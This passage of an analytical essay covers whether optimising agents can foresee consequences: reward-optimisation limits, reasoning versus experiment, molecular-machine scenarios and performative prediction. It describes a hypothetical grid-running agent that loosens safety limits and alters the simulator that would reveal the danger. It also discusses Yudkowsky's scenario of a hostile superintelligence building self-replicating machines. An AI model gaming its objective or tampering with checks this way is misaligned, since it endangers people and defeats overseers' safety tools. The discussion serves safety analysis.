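In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a much stronger result about an idealised agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed, imperfect measure of good outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is fairly safe, but perfect optimisation is catastrophic unless the measure contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. The designer has to convey enough information to identify not just one safe outcome but a great many, because the agent probably can't reach any particular one. In their example, an agent that runs a power grid has to reduce outages. Many outages are protective shutdowns,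 so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this only by grouping outcomes that have identical values, whereas real reward models generalise much more richly. The agent in the theorem also predicts the world correctly, so the catastrophe would surprise its designer but not the agent. But Marklund and colleagues also prove that some measure with very little information can still improve on the starting point if the optimisation is weak enough. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

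How much optimisation is safe depends on how much checking lies behind the measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit in a simple model where true values are normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model the agent learns nothing about the rest. It can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM relevant answers, and the best of n normal draws improves only as the square root of log n. To double the limit, the developers would need to go from a thousand comparisons to roughly a trillion.

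In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed this shape closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but growth proportional to √M fitted much worse.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with ln(pM). Keeping the best of n answers corresponds to a K of about ln n nats, so the number of candidates should grow no faster than roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. An agent can generate more candidates by using more computing power, but it needs somebody to judge the answers to get more comparisons.

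## Can reasoning replace experiment in conditions nobody has tested?

An agent choosing between machines or medicines, rather than written answers, usually needs an experiment to find out which is better. If the agent could work out the result by thinking, it could skip the experiment and still avoid surprises in untested conditions. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is a well-known argument that a mind far more intelligent than ours could work out a great deal this way.

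### The third frame

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and each change conveys one bit. After a month and a half people have about four million bits, which form a picture, and ten years later a second picture starts to arrive. From a handful of these pictures, physicists work out much of the physics of an alien universe with five dimensions. The aliens turn out to be slow and not very intelligent. Before they suspect anything, humanity has talked its way onto their internet and built molecular machines in their world. The story uses its humans to represent a superintelligence and the aliens to represent us.

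Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. One bit of evidence can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits could single out one of about a million equally likely theories. One webcam picture contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky therefore expects that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as curved space and time, by the third frame. He adds that it might still prefer Newton's theory.

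titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, replies that most of those bits are no use for this purpose. Three frames give three positions of the apple, which is just enough to calculate one acceleration. It takes a fourth to check whether the acceleration is constant. Even a long video of constant acceleration would fit Newton's law of gravity, a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or a world where the ground simply pulls everything down.

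Newton's law also implies that apples attract one another, but no webcam could detect the attraction. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a hundredth of a nanometre in the first second, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze would push on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. To measure the attraction between metal balls in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

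Some readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that general relativity is simpler than it looks. Its central equation is short, and a mind used to curved geometry might find it as natural as Newton's law. Others pointed out that the AI would have more evidence than the apple's fall. Apples, cameras and AI systems can exist only under certain laws, so the AI could rule out theories under which nobody would have built it. But titotal had anticipated something like this, and the apple and grass pictures in the essay came from computer animations that used neither Newton's theory nor general relativity.

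Yudkowsky's literal claim holds up fairly well, because putting a theory on a list takes only imagination. But the list would be very long, and an agent about to act needs to know which theory is true, or at least that they all predict the same result. Even in the story, the physicists have to change their best theory a great deal after the third picture.

An AI with internet access could look up general relativity, as titotal acknowledges, but not the result of something nobody had tried. It might fail to work out that result because nobody knows the laws that apply, or because the known laws take too long to calculate with.

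### Unknown laws

Data from tested conditions often fit several theories that disagree elsewhere, which philosophers of science call underdetermination. One example comes from the 1890s, when German physicists were measuring how much light a hot black object gives off at each frequency. Wilhelm Wien's formula of 1896 fitted the early measurements well, but Max Planck replaced it in 1900. Apart from the factors they share, the formulas are:

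Wien: e^(−x)

Planck: 1 / (e^x − 1)

Here x is proportional to the frequency of the light divided by the temperature of the object.

| x | Planck's prediction divided by Wien's |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.007 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 |

Wien's and Planck's formulas for the radiation from a hot body differ more than tenfold when x, the ratio of frequency to temperature in suitable units, is 0.1. A physicist who had measured only above x = 5 could hardly have told them apart. In 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured long infrared waves, where x is small, and found that Wien's formula failed. Planck found his formula almost as soon as he heard the result, and it led to quantum mechanics.

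A cleverer physicist might have found the flaw in classical physics sooner. Its laws implied that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at high frequencies, which is absurd, so reasoning alone could show that something was wrong with them. It's much less clear that reasoning alone could have shown what should replace them.

Good reasoning can also succeed in one case and fail in another that looks just like it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to make Uranus stray from its predicted path, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that place. Mercury strayed too, by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet. There was no such planet, because Mercury strayed for a different reason: Newton's law was slightly wrong. Le Verrier's reasoning was about as good both times, and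 somebody had to search the sky to find out whether it was right. Still, the Mercury case gives Yudkowsky's side some support, because Einstein explained the planet's motion in 1915 using a discrepancy that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years.

In the double-slit experiment, a physicist fires electrons at a screen through a barrier with two narrow slits. Suppose that with either slit open alone, P electrons a minute reach a certain spot. If electrons behave like tiny bullets, opening both slits should add the two results together. Quantum mechanics gives a different answer:

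bullets: 2P

quantum mechanics: 2P × (1 + cos δ)

The angle δ depends on how much farther the spot is from one slit than from the other. As δ varies across the screen, the number of electrons ranges from zero to 4P, so the electrons land in stripes. At some spots, opening a second slit stops electrons from arriving at all. Someone could study the records for each slit alone for years and still be unable to rule out the bullet theory. A narrow slit does spread electrons in a way that hints at waves, but a defender of the theory could attribute the spreading to the slit's edges.

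Claus Jönsson first carried out the double-slit experiment with electrons in 1961. Physicists already knew what to expect, because other experiments had established quantum mechanics in the 1920s. In this case, reasoning did replace the experiment as a way to predict the result, because a well-tested theory already covered the new arrangement.

An agent can partly protect itself by keeping every theory that fits its data and comparing their predictions. It can act with some confidence where the theories agree, and where they disagree it has either a useful experiment to run or a reason not to act. This supports the competence view's premise that a capable agent knows the limits of its foresight. However, the comparison works only if the theories include the true one or something close to it, and no physicist in 1890 was considering quantum mechanics. A superintelligence would presumably consider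 many more theories, and this may be the best way to understand Yudkowsky's argument.

### Known laws and impossible calculations

Most of the matter that engineers work with obeys known physical laws. The Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, describes nearly all of chemistry, but solving it exactly is hopeless for most materials.

In a later essay, titotal explains why. Suppose a computer divides space into K points along each of three directions, so that an electron can be at any of K³ points. Because electrons repel one another, the computer can't treat them separately, and it has to store a number for every combination of positions. For N electrons it needs

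K^(3N) numbers.

If a wavefunction is stored on a grid with ten points in each direction, every extra electron multiplies the number of values by a thousand. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so storing its wavefunction this way would take 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The example in titotal's essay is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and how a solar cell absorbs light. A popular cheap method treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform soup, and its cost grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A better method describes how the electrons affect one another more accurately, but its cost grows with the fourth power. If the cheap method takes a minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer,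 the times are roughly:

| Electrons | Cheap method | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The method that takes less compute often gives less than half of the true band gap. The more accurate one is sometimes almost exactly right, but in the comparison titotal cites, it was off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. At the time of the essay, no practical method could guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary material.

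One reply is that a superintelligence would invent better approximations. titotal answers that there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. That is true, but nobody knows where the limit is. Several readers pointed out that a problem can be very hard in general but easy in the cases people care about.

Later work supports those readers a little. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), Luise and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network to supply the part that physicists have to approximate in the faster kind of calculation. For the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, the error fell to about the level chemists want, and the calculation stayed fast. Most of the training data came from slow, very accurate calculations instead of experiments, so the improvement came largely from computing. The result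 shows that accuracy can improve a lot without an enormous increase in computing, though it doesn't solve the band gap problem.

Better calculation can't supply facts about the particular object in front of the agent. Even an exact solution for silicon would describe a perfect crystal, while a real block contains impurities that somebody has to measure. titotal also imagines an AI trying to guess a person's password after talking with them for a week. If the password is the name of their first cat, and somebody else named the cat before they got it, almost nothing in the conversation bears on the answer. Better calculation also can't supply the exact starting state of a chaotic system.

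### Ways to need less

Existing records contain a lot of evidence that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of papers that hardly anyone had connected. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

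AI systems can do this on a larger scale. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a test of Google's system with José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. Within two days, the system produced the same answer and ranked it first among its hypotheses. Penadés later said that the necessary information had already been published in different places. This is impressive evidence for the value of reading published research, but Penadés knew the hypothesis was right because his team had done the experiments.

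A learned model can also find patterns in old results to avoid a calculation that is too large to run. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and following every atom as it folds would take far too much computing. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. This made many new experiments unnecessary, but AlphaFold 2 had to learn from about 170,000 shapes that biologists had worked out in laboratories over half a century.

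A designer has another advantage over a scientist, who has to study whatever nature provides, because the designer can choose something whose behaviour is easy to calculate. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, used this idea as the basis for a method he calls exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* (2010) explains that an ordinary engineer designs a product to make it, while an exploratory engineer designs one to find out what people could make in future. Drexler's model is early rocketry. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts that the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed more than a century ago that rockets could leave the Earth. He could show this before anyone could build the vehicles because the physics of rockets was already well understood.

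The method can show that something is possible without showing which version will work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an example of Drexler's in which a machine has five essential parts and there are ten plausible designs for each. Suppose every design has an independent one-in-two chance of working. The chance that all ten designs for a part fail is 1 in 1,024, so the chance that some combination works is

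(1 − 1/1,024)⁵ = 99.5%.

But an engineer who picks one design for each part has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of success. The engineer can therefore be nearly sure both that the machine is possible and that the first attempt will fail. Testing the parts separately would take about two tries for each part, or ten altogether. The calculation assumes that the designs fail for unrelated reasons, so having ten designs doesn't help if one overlooked effect ruins them all.

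Rocketry followed a similar pattern. In December 1957, about half a century after Tsiolkovsky's calculations, the first American rocket meant to launch a satellite rose about a metre, fell back and exploded.

### Could anyone build molecular machines at the first attempt?

Yudkowsky has often described a scenario in which a superintelligence designs proteins, has a commercial laboratory make them, and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins assemble into a simple machine that builds better machines, and a few steps later the AI no longer needs people. The scenario is about a hostile AI, but it has become the main test case for whether reasoning can replace experiment.

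*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that reasoning can't replace experiment in untested conditions, at least for now. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because people have thoroughly studied how every component behaves. No comparable set of well-studied parts exists for molecular machines. An AI might know all the relevant physics, but it couldn't simulate a large molecular machine from the basic laws, so it would have to build prototypes and find out how they fail.

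Suppose a machine has n parts that all have to work, and an agent has an independent probability p of judging each one correctly. The chance that the machine works on the first attempt is pⁿ. If p is 99%, that chance is 95% with five parts but about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 parts. To get a 95% chance with 1,000 parts, the agent would need to be right about each part 99.995% of the time. Circuit boards reach roughly that level of reliability per part because millions of identical components have already been in use.

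Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have failed before. In 2008 people told him that not even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and AlphaFold later solved much of it with far less than superintelligence. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could choose proteins that fold especially predictably. This weaker claim looks right, because in 2003 David Baker's laboratory had already designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature and made it, and its actual shape closely matched the design.

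AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, but the machines in the scenario also have to move, react and build other things. There is no database of thousands of working molecular factories to learn from. AlphaFold therefore makes the scenario's first step more believable but adds little support for the later ones.

Other defenders of the scenario point out that a careful designer avoids whatever is hard to predict. They quote Drexler's *Radical Abundance* on how engineers leave safety margins and seal off the working parts of a machine from a messy environment. Water still comes out of the tap even though nobody can predict how it swirls in the pipe. A plan could also include several alternatives for each step, or machines that run tests and correct themselves. These are good ideas, but having the machines run tests only moves the experiments, and they may take place where nobody can supervise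 them.

Drexler expected a gradual path. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he described soft devices made from biological molecules, which people could use to build slightly harder ones, and so on. Soft machines are fairly easy to make but difficult to design, whereas hard ones are simple to design but nobody can make them yet. He also observed that trial and error tends to succeed more often than calculation in drug design, and he hoped that better tools would help calculation by letting researchers test a design almost immediately.

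The National Research Council was more sceptical in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of American nanotechnology research. The council accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their error rates, their speed or the best route to building them. *Molecular manufacturing* (2010) reproduces the passage.

A superintelligence that has only today's data seems more likely to fail than to succeed on its first attempt, although nobody has a good way to calculate the odds. A failure might do no harm, since most failed proteins just sit in the beaker. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that factory-style molecular machinery brings no risk of large unintended physical consequences, because someone would have to make a dangerous product on purpose. His argument doesn't cover the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, which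 copy themselves and spread outdoors, so a partial success with them could be worse than a complete failure.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, reasoning is enough to settle a question because the definitions fix everything that matters, leaving no unknown laws to discover or impurities to measure. A computer can check every step of a fully written-out proof.

Mathematical reasoning can reveal surprises far outside the tested range. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many prime numbers there are below x. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate is too low infinitely often. Yet it is slightly too high for every large x that anyone has checked, a pattern a scientist might reasonably treat as a law. The first case where it is too low is probably near 10³¹⁶, where no computer could ever count the primes.

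Littlewood's proof covers infinitely many cases at once, which no amount of checking could do. In 2026 AI systems resolved several famous open problems in mathematics.

This is strong evidence that a capable reasoner can find a shortcut to solving a problem that looks hopeless by brute force, so people should be more cautious about declaring that a calculation in chemistry will always require too much computation. But calculation can be an obstacle even when the rules are fully known, since nobody has worked out perfect play in chess. These results are also weak evidence about unknown laws, because mathematics has no equivalent of the long-wave infrared measurements that Planck needed.

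### Laboratories

Recent work in biology shows that reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. The company Chai Discovery reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) that its AI model had designed antibodies, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for 52 targets. The team tested at most 20 designs per target and found at least one that worked for half of the targets. With earlier computational methods, fewer than one design in a thousand typically worked, so researchers had to test thousands. But about five in six of the new designs still failed, and the team had to test them to find out which.

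An antibody that sticks to its target may still be a dangerous drug. In 2006, six healthy men in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at 1/500 of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within a day, all six had multiple organ failure, though they survived. Researchers later found that some of the immune cells the drug acts on differ between monkeys and people. The monkey results were consistent with both a safe drug and a very dangerous one, and the scientists had little reason to suspect that the drug was dangerous.

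An AI-led project can also use more experiments when they are cheap. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. The model designed experiments and used the results to design the next batch. It cut the cost by 40%, but only after six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures. If calculation could have identified the best mixture, the laboratory would have needed to test only that one. The system succeeded partly because it could test far more mixtures than a human team would.

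Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists several limits on the returns to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Experiments on cells and animals take time because the organisms grow at their own speed. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people and legal rules slow things down, and nobody can break the laws of physics. His example of missing data is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

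Amodei still thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing faster ways to experiment. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* adds that theory and experiment can partly replace each other, so an AI may need far fewer experiments than people would for the same advance. Neither argument depends on eliminating experiments entirely. Speeding up biology tenfold would also mean more new drugs and organisms each year whose effects people had never seen.

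### When no new experiment is necessary

An agent may need no new experiments if old ones already cover everything the result depends on, including interactions between the parts, which mattered in Thompson's evolved chip. The circuit board meets this condition, and so did the double-slit experiment by 1961. The agent also has to know what its materials really are and finish the calculation, or at least show that the answer lies within safe limits.

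Engineers can go a little beyond the conditions they have tested by leaving a margin for error. In April 1981 NASA put two astronauts on the Space Shuttle's first flight into orbit, relying on years of wind-tunnel tests and calculations instead of an uncrewed trial. During the return, the shuttle's nose pitched up more than the engineers had predicted, because air at such high speeds and temperatures behaved differently from the air in their wind tunnels. To hold the right angle, a flap at the back had to move about twice as far as planned. The flap could move that far, though it would have reached its limit if it had needed to move four times as far as planned, and the crew landed safely.

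## Can an agent foresee a world that its own actions and forecasts change?

People hear forecasts and act on them, whereas the air around the Space Shuttle behaved the same way whatever NASA's engineers had predicted. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate economic forecasting impossible in general, because a forecast with enough authority and reach changes the outcome. For example, if a respected institute announces in spring that wheat will be expensive in autumn, farmers plant more wheat and the price falls.

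Researchers now call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is about. The wheat forecast defeats itself, but a prediction can also fulfil itself, as in the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that Morgenstern thought economic theory and statistics could not overcome the problem. If he was right, the competence view has a serious problem, since a powerful agent would affect people almost everywhere it acted.

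### A forecast that survives publication

Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about prices and one by Herbert Simon about elections. Simon worried that a published poll could make its own forecast wrong in either direction, because some voters switch to the likely winner while others rally to the underdog.

Let p be the forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and let R(p) be the outcome once people have heard it. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. The three economists showed that at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. At p = 0, R(p) − p can't be negative, because no outcome is below 0. At p = 1, it can't be positive, because no outcome is above 1. Since R(p) − p moves continuously from zero or above to zero or below, it must equal zero at some p from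 0 to 1.

So a published forecast can still come true, but the forecaster has to find one that will. One method is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and publish that outcome as the next forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react to each forecast.

Suppose a town forecasts that a share p of residents will attend its yearly festival. A bigger expected crowd attracts more people, so the share who attend is 0.2 + 0.5p. Suppose also that a traffic service forecasts each morning that a share p of drivers will take a coastal road. Drivers avoid the road if they expect it to be busy, so the share who take it is 0.9 − 1.5p, or zero where that would be negative.

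| Forecast | Festival | Coastal road |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2nd | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 4th | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 5th | 0.425 | 0.06 |
| Forecast that would come true | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The festival forecasts settle at 0.4 because each correction halves the remaining error. The traffic forecasts start very close to 0.36 but move away from it because each correction overshoots and makes the error one and a half times as large. Within a few more days, the service wrongly forecasts an empty road one morning and 90% of drivers on it the next.

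A better forecaster would notice the pattern. If the response is a straight line, the results of two different forecasts are enough to calculate 0.36 exactly. A forecaster who knows less can move each new forecast halfway from the last one towards the observed result, which gives 0.375, 0.356 and 0.361 after a first forecast of 0.3. The failure therefore comes from the method, and greater capability helps a lot here. But the forecaster has to publish wrong forecasts to learn the response, which drivers on a coastal road can tolerate.

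### A response with a jump

Continuity matters too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and spend extra resources on students whose chance is low. In an extreme hypothetical version, a student graduates if the school helps and drops out if it doesn't, and the school helps everyone whose forecast is below one half. Raising a student's forecast from 0.49 to 0.5 would then change the outcome from graduating to dropping out.

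No forecast of a student's chance of graduating comes true. A forecast of 0 leads to graduation, a forecast of 1 leads to dropping out, and anything in between is at best half right. If the school corrects its forecast after every class of similar students, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. This story illustrates an example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning. Outcomes often jump like this when somebody acts on a forecast only above or below a cut-off.

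### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues generalised the problem from one number to a predictive model. Their standard example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges borrowers it considers risky more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Borrowers also change their finances to look safer.

Let θ stand for the settings of the model, and let D(θ) be the data that appear once the bank starts using it. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

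PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other settings would predict better on the data it has produced. A bank with a stable model can retrain on its latest data and get the same model.

Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

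ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the world: how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit.
- γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, at the least. A large γ means that the data pin down the best settings firmly.
- β is how strongly a change in the data can tilt the loss, and so pull the best settings to a new place.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal for both the festival and the coastal road, so the condition is ε < 1. The sensitivity ε is 0.5 for the festival and 1.5 for the road.

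All of the conditions are necessary. Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case with a loss that has no curvature, in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the world reacts. They also simulated a bank using the real credit records of 18,357 people, and let the simulated borrowers adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the borrowers reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. These reactions followed a formula, so the simulation checks the theory but doesn't measure how real borrowers behave.

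### Stable but not best

A stable model may still predict worse than other models the bank could have used. A coin example from the same paper, with numbers filled in, shows why. The coin's chance of heads is 0.6, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half.

| | Stable forecast | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Announced chance of heads | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Actual chance of heads | 62.5% | 63.3% |
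| Average squared error | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The stable forecast matches the true odds of heads. The optimal forecast overstates them but has a lower squared error, because overstating them makes heads more likely and the coin less random. A forecaster normally minimizes squared error by reporting honest probabilities, but here the forecaster does so by overstating the odds slightly, so the most accurate forecast is miscalibrated.

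The gain in this case is tiny. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal settings lie close together if the world reacts weakly and the loss is well behaved. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that, in general, stable settings can be far from optimal.

Knowing that a model is optimal is also much harder than knowing that it is stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a bank can check for stability with the data it already has, while checking for optimality requires the data that every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing anyone hears contradicts what they already believe. An agent that judges its foresight by its record may therefore find no errors worth correcting, even though a different choice would have led to a much better outcome.

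### Why power strengthens the reaction

A forecaster can lower its performative risk by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world to where forecasting is easier. A video platform can study what its viewers like. It can also reward creators for making very consistent videos, so that their popularity becomes easier to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much steering a firm could do:

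P = the largest value, over every action f the firm could take, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is the current data of a person u, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. The firm averages the distance between the two over everybody it deals with. Hardt and colleagues proved that steering can reduce the firm's performative risk by at most 4LP, where L is how quickly the loss can change as the data change and P is the firm's performative power. If P is zero, the firm can reduce its risk only by learning.

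In the paper's economic model, a monopoly has the most power, and its power grows if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Better outside options reduce its power. If two firms compete with services that are perfect substitutes, neither has any power at equilibrium. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, and firms that collude can recover the power of a monopoly.

The coastal road shows what power does to prediction. Suppose only half the drivers use the traffic service, and 36% of the others take the road whatever the service forecasts. The overall share is then

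0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 1.5p) = 0.63 − 0.75p

The forecast that comes true is still 0.36, but the sensitivity has fallen to 0.75, so simple correction now works. It stops working once more than two thirds of drivers use the service. The engineers could run the program unchanged for years, watch its errors shrink after every correction, and then see its forecasts start to swing because their accuracy had attracted more customers.

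This is a simple example of the relocation view, because the service's success created conditions in which nobody had tested its method. Splitting the drivers equally between two rival services wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. If both published the same forecast and corrected it in the same way, every driver would still be reacting to the same forecast. A capable agent might calculate the two-thirds limit in advance, but only if it knew how strongly drivers react and thought to look for a limit.

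### Perdomo's theorem

For seventy years, the positive results assumed that the world responds smoothly to forecasts. Perdomo (2025) removed that assumption in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proving that a forecaster can always find predictions of social events that are accurate, in a defined sense, however abruptly people respond. Finding them takes little more data or computing than ordinary forecasting.

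*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains that in the method behind the theorem, each forecast cancels errors left over from earlier ones. The method does not depend on seeing further ahead. In the simplest version, the forecaster says 0 on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. After T days, the sum of the forecasts differs from the number of events by at most 1, so the averages differ by at most 1/T. This holds even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

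Matching averages is a weak standard, because forecasts can meet it even when every one of them is wrong. If the school with the cut-off used this method, its forecasts would run 0, 1, 0, 1 and the outcomes 1, 0, 1, 0, so both would average 0.5.

Perdomo therefore requires the forecasts to pass many tests at once. If x is what the forecaster knows about a person, p is the forecast and y is the outcome, then for every test c in a chosen collection

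| average of c(x, p) × (y − p) | ≤ a small error

A test that always equals 1 compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is all the economists of 1954 asked for. A test that equals 1 for girls and 0 for boys makes the same comparison for girls only. Tests can also depend on the forecast, and one that equals the forecast p is enough to detect the school that is wrong every time. The forecaster runs a more elaborate version of the bookkeeping for n rounds and saves the rule it used in each round. For a new person, it picks one of the saved rules at random and announces that rule's forecast.

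The theorem handles the jump by letting the forecaster choose at random. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and slightly above 50% will see the event about half the time, as forecast. Tests that vary smoothly with the forecast treat the two forecasts nearly the same, so the errors of plus one and minus one point cancel. Morgenstern and the 1954 economists were asking about a single public forecast, and a jump like this one still rules out a correct one.

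The same example shows why a forecaster might not want such predictions. The coin-tossing forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this world, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time, for an error of 0.01. Always announcing 100% would give the same error, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a world has to steer events. But accuracy gives no reason to choose 0% over 100%, or the reverse, even though the choice may matter enormously to everybody else if the event is a graduation or a war.

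The theorem is impressive, but it offers calibration in an averaged sense and much less than foresight.

### Bringing about what one forecasts

Influence still gives the competence view a good argument. A railway company can predict whether a train will leave at 8:15 far better than any outside observer, because it runs the train. The more of the world an agent controls, the more of its forecasts are plans. If several forecasts would come true once announced, as with Merton's bank, the agent can choose the one with the best result. It can also keep a forecast private, although acting on it would still change the world.

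An agent's forecasts can come true and still do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses models that estimate a hospital patient's chance of dying. If doctors see a high estimate and withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies, the estimate looks correct, and nobody learns that the patient might have lived. A model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital has the opposite problem. If nurses follow up the high-risk patients and keep them well, the model looks wrong because its predictions helped prevent those returns. A hospital that judged both models by their apparent accuracy might keep the harmful one.

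Some accidents would therefore never surprise the agent. It correctly expected the death but did not foresee the effect of its own estimate, and its data do not show that error. Fewer surprises are good evidence of fewer accidents only if the agent sometimes finds out what would have happened otherwise.

### Old data and new reactions

An agent's influence also makes its past data less relevant. The economist Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976, in an argument now called the Lucas critique. Patterns in old data depend on how people behaved under the old policy, so those patterns may change when the policy does.

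Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out the size of the effect in a simple case. Suppose each outcome includes α times the forecast the person received. Someone fits a model on data from the time when an old forecasting system was in use, and then a new system replaces it. With squared error as the loss, the fitted model's average loss rises by

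α² × d²

where d² is the average squared difference between the new system's forecasts and the old ones. If α is 0.5 and the forecasts change by 0.1, the extra loss is 0.0025. If they change by 0.4, it is 0.04, or sixteen times as much. An agent that makes bolder changes loses the use of its old data faster than in proportion.

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a bank has always set interest rates by a fixed rule, so borrowers with the same finances paid the same rate. When borrowers with poor finances default, the bank can't tell how much the rate contributed. Its records may fit perfectly with the rate having done a lot of harm or none. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that no amount of such data can distinguish these explanations without further assumptions. The bank could find out by setting some rates at random, but regulators don't allow that. It could also compare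 borrowers just above and just below a cut-off, but the answer may hold only near the cut-off.

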